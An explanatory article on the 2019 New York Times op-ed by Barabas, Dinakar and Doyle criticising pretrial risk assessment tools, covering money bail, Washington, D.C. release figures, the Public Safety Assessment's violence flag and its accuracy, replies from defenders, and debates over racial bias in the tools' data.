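# The 2019 New York Times op-ed by Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle on pretrial risk assessment

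## What did the op-ed argue, and how did it reach the public?

On 17 July 2019, The New York Times published *The Problems With Risk Assessment Tools*, an opinion article by Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle about the algorithms that many American courts consult when they decide whom to jail before trial. Barabas and Dinakar were research scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Doyle was a lawyer at Harvard Law School's Criminal Justice Policy Program. They argued that the algorithms make future violence look more predictable than it is, and that courts using them may entrench the fears that keep so many unconvicted Americans in jail. The article linked to a longer statement from a group of researchers, which contains most of the technical argument and all of the argument about race.

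### Money bail and the turn to risk scores

Pretrial detention means holding an accused but legally innocent person in jail before trial. In *Jail Inmates in 2024*, a federal Bureau of Justice Statistics report, Zeng (2026) counted 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails at midyear 2024, or 68% of all inmates. The count includes some people held for reasons other than a pending charge. Ten years earlier the number was similar, around 440,000, but the share was 59% because jails held far more convicted people.

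Money bail is the traditional way to get out of jail before trial. A judge sets a sum, which the accused person hands over as security for returning to court. Anyone who cannot raise the whole sum can pay a bondsman to guarantee it. Byrd (2020), in *What the Heck Do Bondsmen Actually Do?*, put the average charge at 10% of the bond's face value, so a $5,000 bond costs about $500, which is not refunded. People who cannot pay the $500 stay in jail, however little danger they pose. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that in 2017 a federal judge, Lee Rosenthal, found that Harris County, Texas, denied due process to poor defendants whom it kept in jail for "their inability to pay".

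Reformers also doubted that money bail worked. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) cited research in which high bail amounts led to more reoffending in the long run, probably because they often end in detention. The paper described the reform movement as a shift from a "resource-based" system, where release depends on what a person can pay, to a "risk-based" one, where it depends on what the person is likely to do. A risk-based system needs a way to estimate risk, such as pretrial risk assessments, which are statistical tools that score an arrested person's chance of missing court or being arrested again while on release.

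The op-ed's main example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the work of Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The op-ed speaks of "big data", but the finished tool is a points table that would fit on a page or two. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists its nine factors:

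- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- any charge already pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Different selections of these factors produce three results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for any new arrest. The third, for a new violent arrest, is also calculated in points, but the judge sees it as a yes-or-no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires that format and forbids courts to merge the three results into one. Each locality writes its own release conditions matrix, a table that turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release with no conditions or release under supervision. The judge does not have to follow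 the recommendation.

### The argument

The three authors began by citing *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the Supreme Court called liberty the norm and detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". They wrote that American practice is the reverse, since the country has 4% of the world's population and 20% of its pretrial jail population. *Salerno* is an awkward case for them to cite, because the Court upheld a federal law allowing judges to detain people as dangerous. The Court, then, approved the exception, and the dispute is over how wide it has become.

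They argued that it has become so wide because judges are afraid. From their research with judges, they concluded that the most important question at a bail hearing is whether the person will commit a violent crime. One judge told them, "You don't want to be the judge that releases someone" who then does something horrible. They quoted only this judge and didn't say how many others they had spoken to. Still, the incentive is easy to understand, because a judge takes the blame when a released person kills someone, while nobody can identify the detained people who would have done no harm.

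They argued that this fear is out of proportion. Violence by people awaiting trial is uncommon, even in cities with high crime and high release rates. Washington, D.C., releases 94% of the people it accuses, and only 2% of those released are arrested for a violent crime before trial. Many states nonetheless lock up 30% or more of the people awaiting trial.

Risk assessments were supposed to correct the judges' error, but the authors argued that the tools also fail because pretrial violence is so rare that a statistical model will find almost nobody who is more likely than not to commit it. Even among people the PSA flags, they noted, 92% will not be arrested for a violent crime. Judges see only the flag, without a probability or margin of error, and a judge who already fears the worst could easily read it as a warning and jail more people than the facts justify. The authors offered no data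 on how judges had responded to flags, so this last claim was a prediction.

Their remedy, given in one short closing paragraph, was that governments should look beyond preventive jailing and pursue public safety through "broader social policies and community investment". They named no programme and did not explain how judges should decide immediate cases without a score. If fear drives judges to detain people, removing the score would not remove that fear. They also said nothing about money bail, a striking omission in an article about bail reform, since supporters were offering the tools as a replacement for money bail.

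### Washington's figures, then and now

Washington matters a good deal to this argument because it is the only place for which the authors gave both a release rate and a rate of violent arrest. Official figures are close to theirs. The Pretrial Services Agency for the District of Columbia, a federal body, counted 19,656 pretrial releases in 20,928 criminal cases in its *FY 2017 Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants within Washington, DC*. That is a release rate of 94%, though it counts cases rather than people. (In the titles of the agency's documents, "PSA" means the agency, not the risk assessment tool with the same initials.) The nearest official figure for violence is in the agency's *PSA's Risk Assessment Ensures Fair Administration of Pretrial Justice* (2022), which reports that, on a five-year average, less than 2% of released people were accused of a violent crime.

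The city now releases a somewhat smaller share of defendants before trial. The agency's *Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants in the Superior Court* (2026) puts the rate at 89% for fiscal 2025, or 13,406 of 15,064 cases, up from a low of 85% in 2021 and 2022. Since 2017, the rate has fallen most for felonies, from 79% to 66%, and for misdemeanours it has fallen from 98% to 96%.

| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2025 |
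|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 20,928 | 15,064 |
| Released before trial, all cases | 94% | 89% |
| Released before trial, felonies | 79% | 66% |
| Released before trial, misdemeanours | 98% | 96% |
| Held until the case ended | 6% | 11% |

Of the 19,007 people who awaited trial in the community in fiscal 2025, police rearrested 0.5% for a violent crime and 12% for any offense, according to the agency's *Key Data and Operational Information FY 2025* (2025). The violent rearrest figure is lower than the op-ed's 2%, but this doesn't show that the rate fell, because the agency changed the period it counts. In *Washington, DC Pretrial Facts and Figures* (2018), it counted people as arrest-free if they weren't arrested during the whole pretrial period. In *PSA Performance Outcomes* (2026), it counts only the fiscal year, which is a shorter window for anyone whose case runs past the year's end.

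These rates are also limited as evidence of how rare pretrial violence is, because they cover only people whom judges chose to release. In 2025, 96% of those people faced charges for non-violent crimes. Among released people originally charged with a violent crime, the rate of new violent arrest was higher, at 1.3%, or nine people. Violent rearrest was still very uncommon in this group, so the authors' basic point holds.

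The op-ed took its best example of safe release from Washington, D.C., but did not mention that the city scores every defendant for risk, the practice its authors wanted to end. The city's Pretrial Services Agency has used some form of risk assessment since 1967 and claims the longest continuous use in the field. Its current instrument weighs 43 factors, including drug tests and social circumstances, compared with nine in the Public Safety Assessment. EPIC (2020), a privacy group that obtained the agency's records, reported that officials had cut the list from 70 factors in 2019, the year of the op-ed.

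That does not make the tool responsible for the release rate. The agency maintains that its risk levels shape the conditions of release and are "never used as the basis for detention". The law also affects who is released. Staudt (2026) recounts in *Bad Omens*, an article for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, that Washington all but abolished cash bail in 1992. Anyone a judge detains at first appearance has a right to a hearing within three to five days, and in 2025 half of the cases that began in detention later led to release. Washington is good evidence that a court can score people and still release most of them, but it doesn't show whether the same court would release more or fewer without the scores.

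The system is also under political attack. Staudt describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would bring cash bail back to the city for some charges and require detention for others. The ACLU of DC's *ACLU-D.C. to the D.C. Council* (2026) warned on 30 November that the Council was due to hold a first reading the next day of a bill that would make permanent a wider presumption of detention, which the city first adopted in 2024. That presumption is based on the charge rather than the circumstances of the individual case.

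### From a conference paper to The Times

Barabas and Dinakar had been working towards the op-ed since at least late 2017, when they circulated *Interventions over Predictions*, a paper written with Joichi Ito (then director of the MIT Media Lab), Madars Virza of MIT and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. They took it to a computing conference in New York in February 2018. Critics and defenders of risk assessment were then arguing about which definition of fairness a tool should satisfy. Barabas and her colleagues thought this debate had skipped the prior question of what the tools are for.

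They pointed out that most risk assessments rely on regression, a statistical method used in this field for decades, and have little to do with modern artificial intelligence. Regression identifies characteristics associated with rearrest rather than its causes, and someone who confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy. They borrowed an example from the researchers Prins and Reich. If heavy policing of a neighbourhood increases both rearrests and resentment of the police, resentment will predict rearrest fairly well. But therapy for resentful people will not reduce rearrests while the policing stays the same.

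To learn what reduces risk, a court system has to intervene and compare results. In the cleanest design, officials randomly assign people to a programme or to no programme and compare how they fare. The paper cites a trial of this kind in Philadelphia, where light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. Machine learning would still be used to search the data for factors worth testing. At the bail stage, courts would ask what would bring a person back to court without a new arrest, instead of how dangerous that person is. The authors conceded that such experiments are hard to run.

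In 2018, the group wanted to rebuild risk assessment as a diagnostic tool for bail decisions as well as sentencing and probation. By the summer of 2019, four of its five members had signed a statement that risk assessment's technical problems "cannot be resolved".

That document is *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), by Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues. Its earliest known appearance was as an enclosure to a letter dated 30 June 2019 to Judge Robbin Stuckert, who chaired an Illinois Supreme Court commission then reviewing the state's pretrial practices. Eighteen people signed in their personal capacities, and 12 of them listed an affiliation with MIT or Harvard Law School. The others included Ruha Benjamin of Princeton, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Timnit Gebru of Black in AI and Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

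The statement covers more than the op-ed. Besides the argument about violence, it explains in detail how racial disparities in policing and prosecution distort the tools' data. It also objects that the tools measure the wrong things. Under the law, judges are supposed to assess the risk of flight and serious harm, but many tools combine missed court dates and new arrests into a single "failure" score, and one Colorado tool counts any new criminal filing, including traffic stops, as a threat to public safety. The PSA reports its three results separately, so it avoids the first problem, but its score for new arrests is still broad in that it counts arrests by citation or summons. Like the op-ed, the statement ends by recommending "other reforms" without naming them. Illinois has since abolished cash bail.

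By mid-July the list of signatories had grown to 27. In a post for the MIT Media Lab, also titled *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle listed the signatories' universities as MIT, Harvard, Princeton, NYU, UC Berkeley and Columbia. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also posted the statement, along with letters submitting it to California, Los Angeles and Missouri. Zittrain and Martha Minow, directors of the center, had signed the statement.

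The Times article followed on 17 July. It ended with a notice about the newspaper's own collection of readers' data and an invitation to follow the Privacy Project on Twitter. Both were standard in the Privacy Project, a series on technology and privacy that the paper's opinion section ran that year, so the article was almost certainly part of it.

*Do risk assessment tools accurately predict future behavior?*, an item in the IAPP's daily digest for privacy professionals, summarised the op-ed. MIT News listed it among press appearances by the institute's staff, and a course reader on Harvard's H2O platform, "Ethics and Governance of AI (Fall 2019)", included it.

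The bail industry preferred the researchers' statement to the op-ed. In October 2019 a blog post, Professional Bondsmen of Texas' *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns*, quoted the researchers' warnings to California and Missouri and did not mention the op-ed. Mike Byrd, the source of the 10% figure above, was president of this trade association in 2020. Its *Welcome New Members 7/1/2023* (2023) describes its members as men and women in the bail bond business. They had an obvious interest in the subject, since courts that release people based on a risk score have less need of bondsmen. The statement was easy for them to use because neither it nor the op-ed criticizes money bail, although Barabas, Dinakar, Ito and Zittrain had called money bail ineffective in their paper the year before.

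### The defenders' position

Arnold Ventures had set out its views before the op-ed appeared, in reply to other critics. In July 2018 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), as it was then called, told a coalition of civil rights groups that risk assessments do not make release decisions but give judges information they "can choose to consider — or not". The foundation agreed with the coalition that real reform takes more than introducing a tool. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), issued that April, adds that the organisation had published the PSA's factors and formula, had spent millions on research into such tools, and wanted fewer people in American jails, an aim it shared with Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle.

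Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied directly to the op-ed two days later in the legal news service Law360. The title of their article, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, came from the film about arresting murderers before they kill, which the op-ed had invoked. Sarah Desmarais, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, had developed risk assessment tools. Brandon Garrett is a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist there whose laboratory builds machine learning models.

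They agreed with much of the op-ed, writing that jails hold at least half a million people awaiting trial, many only because they cannot afford bail, and that communities need investment. But they said the statement contained inaccuracies. For instance, they disputed its claim that most risk assessments are proprietary and closed to inspection, replying that most pretrial tools publish their items and scoring rules. They were right about at least the PSA, whose points table anyone can look up.

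Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin's larger complaint was that calling risk assessment fundamentally flawed suggests that courts should "abandon reforms and keep things the way they are". A judge without a tool still makes a prediction, in a few minutes, usually from the criminal record and the charge, and often sets cash bail based on it. The complaint is unfair to the op-ed, which condemned the existing system in its opening lines. But it does expose a gap in the op-ed's remedy, because investing in communities does not settle what a judge should do with the next defendant. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin proposed improving the tools and the way courts present the results. They also suspected that the real problem might be judges' "deep-seated reluctance to release", which is very close to the op-ed's diagnosis. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle feared that a score would reinforce that reluctance, while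 Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin hoped that better information would help to overcome it.

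## Can a risk assessment tell who will commit violence before trial?

A risk score can only calm a fearful judge if it contains real information about violence. The PSA's violence flag draws on five facts about the accused person. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| The current charge is violent | 2 |
| The current charge is violent and the person is 20 or younger | 1 more |
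| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

The total runs from 0 to 7, and anyone with four or more points gets the flag. *PSA Scoring Grids*, a chart from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, has the same points and threshold.

A 20-year-old arrested for a violent offence while another charge is pending gets two points for the current charge, one for his age and one for the pending case. Those four points are enough for the judge to see a flag, even if no court has ever convicted him of anything. At 21 he would have scored three and had no flag. A person whose current charge is non-violent can reach four points only with a pending charge and at least three violent convictions. The flag therefore depends heavily on the current charge, which nobody has yet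 proved.

### What the 92% figure means

*Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* gives the op-ed's 92% figure alongside the figure for people who were not flagged. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of people with a flag had no arrest for a violent crime, compared with 98% of those without one.

The op-ed used only the 92% figure and presented it as something the PSA "predicts". The figure describes what happened to past defendants, and the rate could be different in another county. Leaving out the 98% was the more serious fault, because readers cannot tell from the 92% alone whether flagged people differ from anyone else.

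Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle also used arrest data to draw a conclusion about behaviour, writing that the vast majority of even the highest-risk people "will not commit a violent crime". Arrests undercount violence, since police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes, according to the researchers' own statement. The conclusion probably still holds, because even if twice as many flagged people committed violence as the arrests suggest, 84% would have committed none.

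To combine the two figures, suppose a court releases 1,000 people, 100 of whom were flagged. The 10% share is illustrative but plausible. In Pierce County, Washington, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research found that more than 90% of people scored too low on the violence scale to be flagged.

| | Arrested for violence | Not arrested for violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 92 | 100 |
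| Not flagged | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Everyone | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

Police arrest flagged people for violence at four times the rate of the others, so the flag is informative. But it is a poor yes-or-no forecast. It is right about 890 people: the 8 flagged people whom police arrest for violence and the 882 unflagged people whom they do not. A forecast that police would arrest nobody for violence would be right about 974.

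This arithmetic underlies the op-ed's remark that tools "calibrated to be as accurate as possible" would predict that every person is unlikely to commit a violent crime. The remark conflates accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, with calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on algorithms and judges, calls accuracy "coarse and often misleading" because a model that never predicts a rare event will nearly always be right. A tool that gave each flagged person in the example an 8% chance of violent arrest, and everyone else 2%, would be perfectly calibrated. It would rate all 1,000 people as unlikely to be arrested for violence and still separate a higher-risk group from a lower-risk one. The PSA's format does not show courts these percentages, which would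 give them both a calibrated forecast and a way to distinguish the groups. *Man and Machine* also notes that very few validation studies report calibration.

Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle had a stronger case when they wrote that it is virtually impossible to identify people who are more likely than not to commit violence. In the example, the odds that police will arrest a given person for violence are 26 to 974, or about 1 to 37. To find a group with even odds, a tool would need a warning sign 37 times as common among the 26 who are arrested as among the 974 who are not. The flag is only about three times as common, appearing for 31% of the 26 and 9% of the 974.

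If the judge jailed all 100 flagged people, the court would prevent up to 8 violent arrests and hold 92 people whom police would not have arrested for violence, or between 11 and 12 unnecessary detentions for each arrest prevented. The other 18 violent arrests would still happen. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable is not a statistical question, and the answer depends on how the court responds to a flag. The 92 mistakes matter much less if the response is a weekly phone call.

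### Ranking people by risk

In their Law360 reply, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin objected that the tools estimate relative rather than absolute risk, so researchers judge them by how well they rank people. They accepted that predictions of crime over a short period are very uncertain, but argued that predictions over longer periods are less so. Because short-term and long-term risk are related, they argued, a tool can still identify which people are riskier than others.

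The fourfold difference supports them, but a ranking does not show whether the people at the top are dangerous enough to jail. Those people may be more likely than others to commit violence and still be unlikely to do so. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle were writing about absolute risk, which is what matters when a judge chooses between release and jail, and the reply does not refute their argument about it.

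Sarah Desmarais, John Monahan and James Austin defended risk assessment more fully in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021). Desmarais, one of the Law360 writers, had by then moved to the firm Policy Research Associates. Monahan was at the University of Virginia School of Law and Austin at the JFA Institute. Their article grew out of an open letter to the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk assessment and then, in 2020, called for abolishing it.

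They responded to the objection that pretrial violence is too rare to predict, which they attributed to Barabas and her colleagues, among others. They agreed that violence is rare, with typically less than 1% to 3% of released people rearrested for it, but said the tools predict new violent crime "much better than chance" and about as well as risk assessments used elsewhere. Like the Law360 writers, they compared the tools with a hurried judge rather than with perfection, and they cited decades of research in many fields that favours statistical predictions over unaided human ones.

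That research gives good reason to expect a tool to predict more accurately than a judge, but it didn't compare the violence flag with judges' predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that direct comparisons of algorithms and people in criminal justice are hard to do and have given mixed results.

AUC is the usual measure of how much better than chance the tools perform. It is the chance that a tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example of 1,000 people, the flag has an AUC of 0.61. If a random person whom police arrested for violence is paired with a random person whom they did not, both will have the same result in about two pairs out of three, so the flag cannot separate them. In most of the other pairs, the flagged person is the one arrested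 for violence.

Published results for the PSA are similar. *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts using the tool, covers three large validations. The fourth result below comes from *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, by researchers at the University of New Mexico.

| Place and year of study | Cases | AUC for violent arrest |
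|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2018 | over 168,000 | above 0.64 |
| Lucas County, Ohio, 2020 | nearly 50,000 | above 0.60 |
| Harris County, Texas, 2020 | over 60,000 | above 0.60 |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico, 2024 | 22,387 | 0.62 for the points scale, 0.57 for the flag |

The strongest result comes from a Kentucky study, *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation funded. The funding is a reason to give weight to the other three results, though it doesn't make this one wrong.

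With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain the results, but "much better than chance" is a generous description of 0.57, or even 0.62. The PSA's results also don't clearly match those of tools used elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 meta-analysis, covering nine instruments and 13 countries, in which the average AUC for violent offending was 0.72.

The Bernalillo study is especially useful because it tests the flag separately from the underlying six-level scale. Reducing the scale to two categories loses information, which is the researchers' main explanation for the flag's lower score. Judges get the weaker yes-or-no version because the PSA's rules require it. The study also found no significant correlation between violent arrest and the extra point for people aged 20 or younger, which put the young man in the first example over the threshold. A county that finds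 the same thing can't drop the item, because the tool's core requirements, as summarized by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, prohibit changing the factors or their points.

### Seventeen times, four times or twice

Supporters once made a far larger claim for the flag. In the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), a report on Kentucky, the foundation announced that flagged defendants were rearrested for violence at 17 times the rate of everyone else. The report covered 56,866 people whom Kentucky jails had booked and released in the second half of 2013. Set beside the other available figures, it looks like this:

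| Data | Share flagged | Violent arrests, flagged | Violent arrests, not flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, late 2013 | 6% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Data used to build the PSA | not given | 8% | 2% | 4 |
| Bernalillo County felony cases, 2017–2023 | 17% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 2 |

The rate for flagged people hardly changes from row to row, so almost all of the difference in the ratios comes from the unflagged group. When the unflagged rate is as low as 0.5%, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If 2% of Kentucky's unflagged defendants had been arrested for violence, the headline figure would have been "four times".

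The foundation did not explain why Kentucky's unflagged rate was so low. It acknowledged that a small number of cases were still open, so arrest rates might rise slightly, but a few open cases could hardly account for the whole gap. Kentucky may simply have had fewer violent arrests among released people, about 1% overall on these figures. Bernalillo County's rate was 4.8%, and it uses the tool only for people charged with felonies, which probably raises the risk in both groups. (A footnote in the Bernalillo study also puts the flag's threshold one step higher than the published grid does, so the comparison may not be exact.)

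The early Kentucky result also looks too good. Its figures imply an AUC of about 0.73 for the flag. In the later validations that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reviewed, none of the PSA's three scales had an AUC above 0.68. Even if the 17-fold difference was real, 91% of Kentucky's flagged defendants had no violent arrest, almost exactly the share that Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle objected to in the op-ed.

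The Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research summary reports violent arrest rates in the development data of 4% to 11% for flagged people and 1% to 3% for the rest. Within each group, the rates probably rise with the underlying points. If so, the 20-year-old with four points had a risk of about 4%, much closer to the 3% of an unflagged person just below the threshold than to the 11% of someone at the top of the scale. The judge would see the same flag for him as for the person at 11%.

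### Do everyone's risks overlap?

The signatories of the researchers' statement wrote what the op-ed only hinted at, that models can predict a person's violence reliably only within very large ranges, "such as twenty to sixty percent". They argued that virtually everyone's range therefore overlaps with everyone else's, making it impossible to tell high-risk people from low-risk ones. They added that no statistical remedy existed yet.

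For this they cited a single paper, Hart and Cooke's *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (2013). Hart and Cooke built a new risk assessment from a follow-up study of 90 adult male sex offenders. Its scores predicted failure moderately well for the group, but the margins of error around each man's estimate were very large. Hart and Cooke concluded that, without major advances in understanding the causes of violence, such tools cannot estimate anyone's probability of future violence with reasonable precision.

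The paper is weak support for a claim about bail. The men it studied were convicted offenders in Canada, not people awaiting trial in the United States. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) pointed out that only 16 of the 90 men had "failed", over an average of 4.2 years, and that a new investigation was enough to count as a failure. The model used four variables, which is a lot for a sample with only 16 failures, so wide margins of error were to be expected.

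Imrey and Dawid also showed that Hart and Cooke had misread their own margins of error. Those margins describe the average risk of all the people who share a score, and they shrink as data accumulate, roughly halving when the number of people quadruples. Harris, Lowenkamp and Hilton (2015), in *Evidence for Risk Estimate Precision*, tested this on samples of up to 26,642 offenders, using a tool for people already convicted. They found that individual estimates become precise when the sample is large enough.

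The Bernalillo figures allow the same check for the PSA. A standard calculation based on 3,785 flagged cases and 18,602 unflagged ones puts the violent arrest rate between about 7.8% and 9.6% for flagged cases and between 3.7% and 4.3% for unflagged ones. These ranges are narrow and far apart. A range of 20% to 60% also cannot describe pretrial violence, since the highest rate reported for flagged people is 11%.

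In a deeper version of the argument, "individual risk" means the risk peculiar to one person, beyond what he shares with others who have the same score. Imrey and Dawid offered a thought experiment about this. Suppose 60% of a group reoffend. Perhaps every member had a 60% chance, or perhaps 60% of them were certain to reoffend and the rest were certain not to. If you pick two members at random, the chance in both cases is 36% that both reoffend, 48% that exactly one does, and 16% that neither does. If researchers observe each person only once, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

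Such data therefore cannot yield any margin of error for a purely individual risk. In 2007, Hart, Cooke and their colleague Michie tried to calculate one by entering a sample size of one into a formula meant for groups. For a group in which 13% reoffended, this gave a range of 0% to 84%. The calculation also required 13% of one person to reoffend, which is impossible. Imrey and Dawid called such results "numerological rather than statistical".

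So the tools can separate groups by risk, but a judge cannot learn from them how the defendant in the courtroom differs from other people with the same score. The psychiatrist Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argued that group figures can still guide a decision about one person, and that people rely on them constantly. Three-quarters of the cards in a deck are not diamonds, so 75 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next card is not a diamond, even though nobody knows what that card will be. Insurers set premiums in the same way. Mossman sympathised with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, but he regarded this as a moral or legal objection that no calculation of margins of error could prove or refute.

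All three replies to Hart and Cooke appeared in 2015, four years before the statement, but its signatories mentioned none of them. The signatories could have raised better objections. Imrey and Dawid, who took no position on whether courts should use risk assessments, warned that a tool may not work in communities unlike those where it was developed, and that it may go out of date as rates of violence change. Mossman added that a tool can rank people equally well in two places even if the same score means a different probability in each. In Bernalillo County, for example, unflagged defendants had a violent arrest rate of 4.0%, which was high enough for a flag in the data used to build the PSA.

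## Are the tools racially biased, and did the op-ed say so?

The op-ed does not mention race. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle noted that some algorithms use a person's ZIP code or whether the person rents a home. Both can correlate with race, but the PSA uses neither. The charge of racial bias is in the researchers' statement.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin later cited the op-ed and three other works for the view that the tools are inaccurate, "inherently biased" against Black people and other marginalized groups, and likely to worsen racial disparities in jails. Only the claim about accuracy appears in the op-ed.

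### The statement's argument

The signatories of *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* reasoned in four steps:

1. The tools learn from records of arrests, charges, convictions and sentences.
2. Those records reflect unequal treatment, because police and courts have dealt more harshly with Black and Latino people than with white people for the same conduct.
3. Tools that use distorted records produce distorted scores.
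4. No technical fix exists.

Most of their evidence supports the claim of unequal treatment. Police are three times as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers during routine stops, they wrote, although searches of drivers of colour generally turn up contraband less often. Prosecutors bring more severe charges against Black defendants, even after researchers control for many other differences between cases. According to the statement, Black people are 83% more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22 and 235% more likely at 27, though both groups use it at similar rates.

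The statement misdescribes those two figures, which come from Mitchell and Caudy's *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (2015). The paper used a survey that followed 8,901 young Americans from 1997 to 2009. The figures are for the odds of any drug arrest, including arrests for selling drugs, and do not account for how much each person offended. When Mitchell and Caudy accounted for reported drug use, drug sales, other crime and living in an inner-city gang neighbourhood, about 87% of the gap remained.

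Even with these corrections, the survey supports the signatories. In it, 57% of Black and 63% of white respondents reported a drug offence, yet police arrested 10.4% of Black respondents and 6.8% of white respondents on a drug charge. People may misreport their offences, and Mitchell and Caudy had no direct measure of police bias, so they inferred it from the gap that nothing else explained. They found no similar gap for Hispanic respondents, which weakens the statement's claim about Latino people, at least for drug arrests.

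The op-ed was about violence, and the gap in drug arrests may not exist for violent arrests. Police probably have more choice about whom to search for marijuana than about whether to arrest someone for a stabbing. But a drug conviction can still affect the PSA's violence flag. Two men of 25, each arrested for a violent offence while another charge is pending, would each have three points, one short of a flag. Suppose both smoked marijuana in their teens, but police searched only one of them, and a court convicted him. That conviction would add a point, so only he would get the flag.

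### Biased inputs and a biased outcome

In their Law360 reply, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin said it was inaccurate to claim that many tools rely on arrest records, because most tools, including the PSA, do not. They were right that the PSA gives no points for past arrests as such. But the statement's objection also covered charges, convictions and sentences, and the PSA counts all three.

Pending charges show how such a factor can mislead. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) cites a study of 10,753 San Francisco cases, in which cases against Black people took 90 days on average and cases against white people 77.5 days. The longer a case stays open, the more likely a new arrest is to come while a charge is pending. Two people who behave identically can therefore get different scores because a court took longer with one of their cases.

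Removing biased inputs would not be enough, because the outcome a tool predicts can also be biased. The PSA predicts new arrests as well as missed court dates. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20 out of 100 people commit an offence while on release. Police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, so the records show 10 arrests in the first and 5 in the second. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first group as twice as risky, and researchers would not detect this bias by checking its predictions against arrest records.

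Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin conceded that most validation studies count new arrests, but they blamed the studies rather than the tools and suggested testing the tools against other signs of crime. That is too generous to the PSA, because its developers used arrest data to build the tool as well as to test it.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin went further in 2021, writing that any assessment based on official records "will have some level of bias". They recommended that researchers also measure crime by convictions, filed charges or self-reports. By the statement's reasoning, convictions and charges have the same fault as arrests. Self-reports avoid that fault, but people awaiting trial have a reason not to admit to a new crime.

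Researchers who share the statement's concern about bias have challenged its claim that no technical fix exists. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalysed data on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that the news organisation ProPublica had investigated in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that the data were racially biased and that models such as COMPAS made the bias worse. But they found that fairness constraints, which limit how far a model's predictions may differ between groups, could reduce the bias without necessarily making the model worse at predicting actual crime.

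If Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the model adds bias of its own, technical fixes can help. It is hard to know how much, because they acknowledged that reliable data exist on whom police arrest but not on who commits crimes. Their finding also concerns COMPAS, and may not hold for the PSA's points table.

### Judges see the same record

Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin also compared the tools with unaided judges on race. They pointed out that a judge can see the defendant's race and usually reads the same criminal record that the tool uses. Judges would still have this information if the tool were abolished. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin added that a tool's weights can be inspected, and that a biased formula is easier to correct than a biased judge.

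This is a good reason to doubt that bias would disappear if courts stopped using the scores, but it does not show that adding a score makes decisions fairer. A judge who reads the record and then sees the score might even count the same convictions twice.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), by Picard, Watkins and colleagues at the Center for Court Innovation in New York, contains the most detailed comparison, by race, of judges' decisions with a tool's. With support from Arnold Ventures, they built a nine-factor tool for research and ran a simulation, applying it to more than 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015. No judge saw the scores. The tool predicted any new arrest within two years, which is longer than most cases last, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretrial violence.

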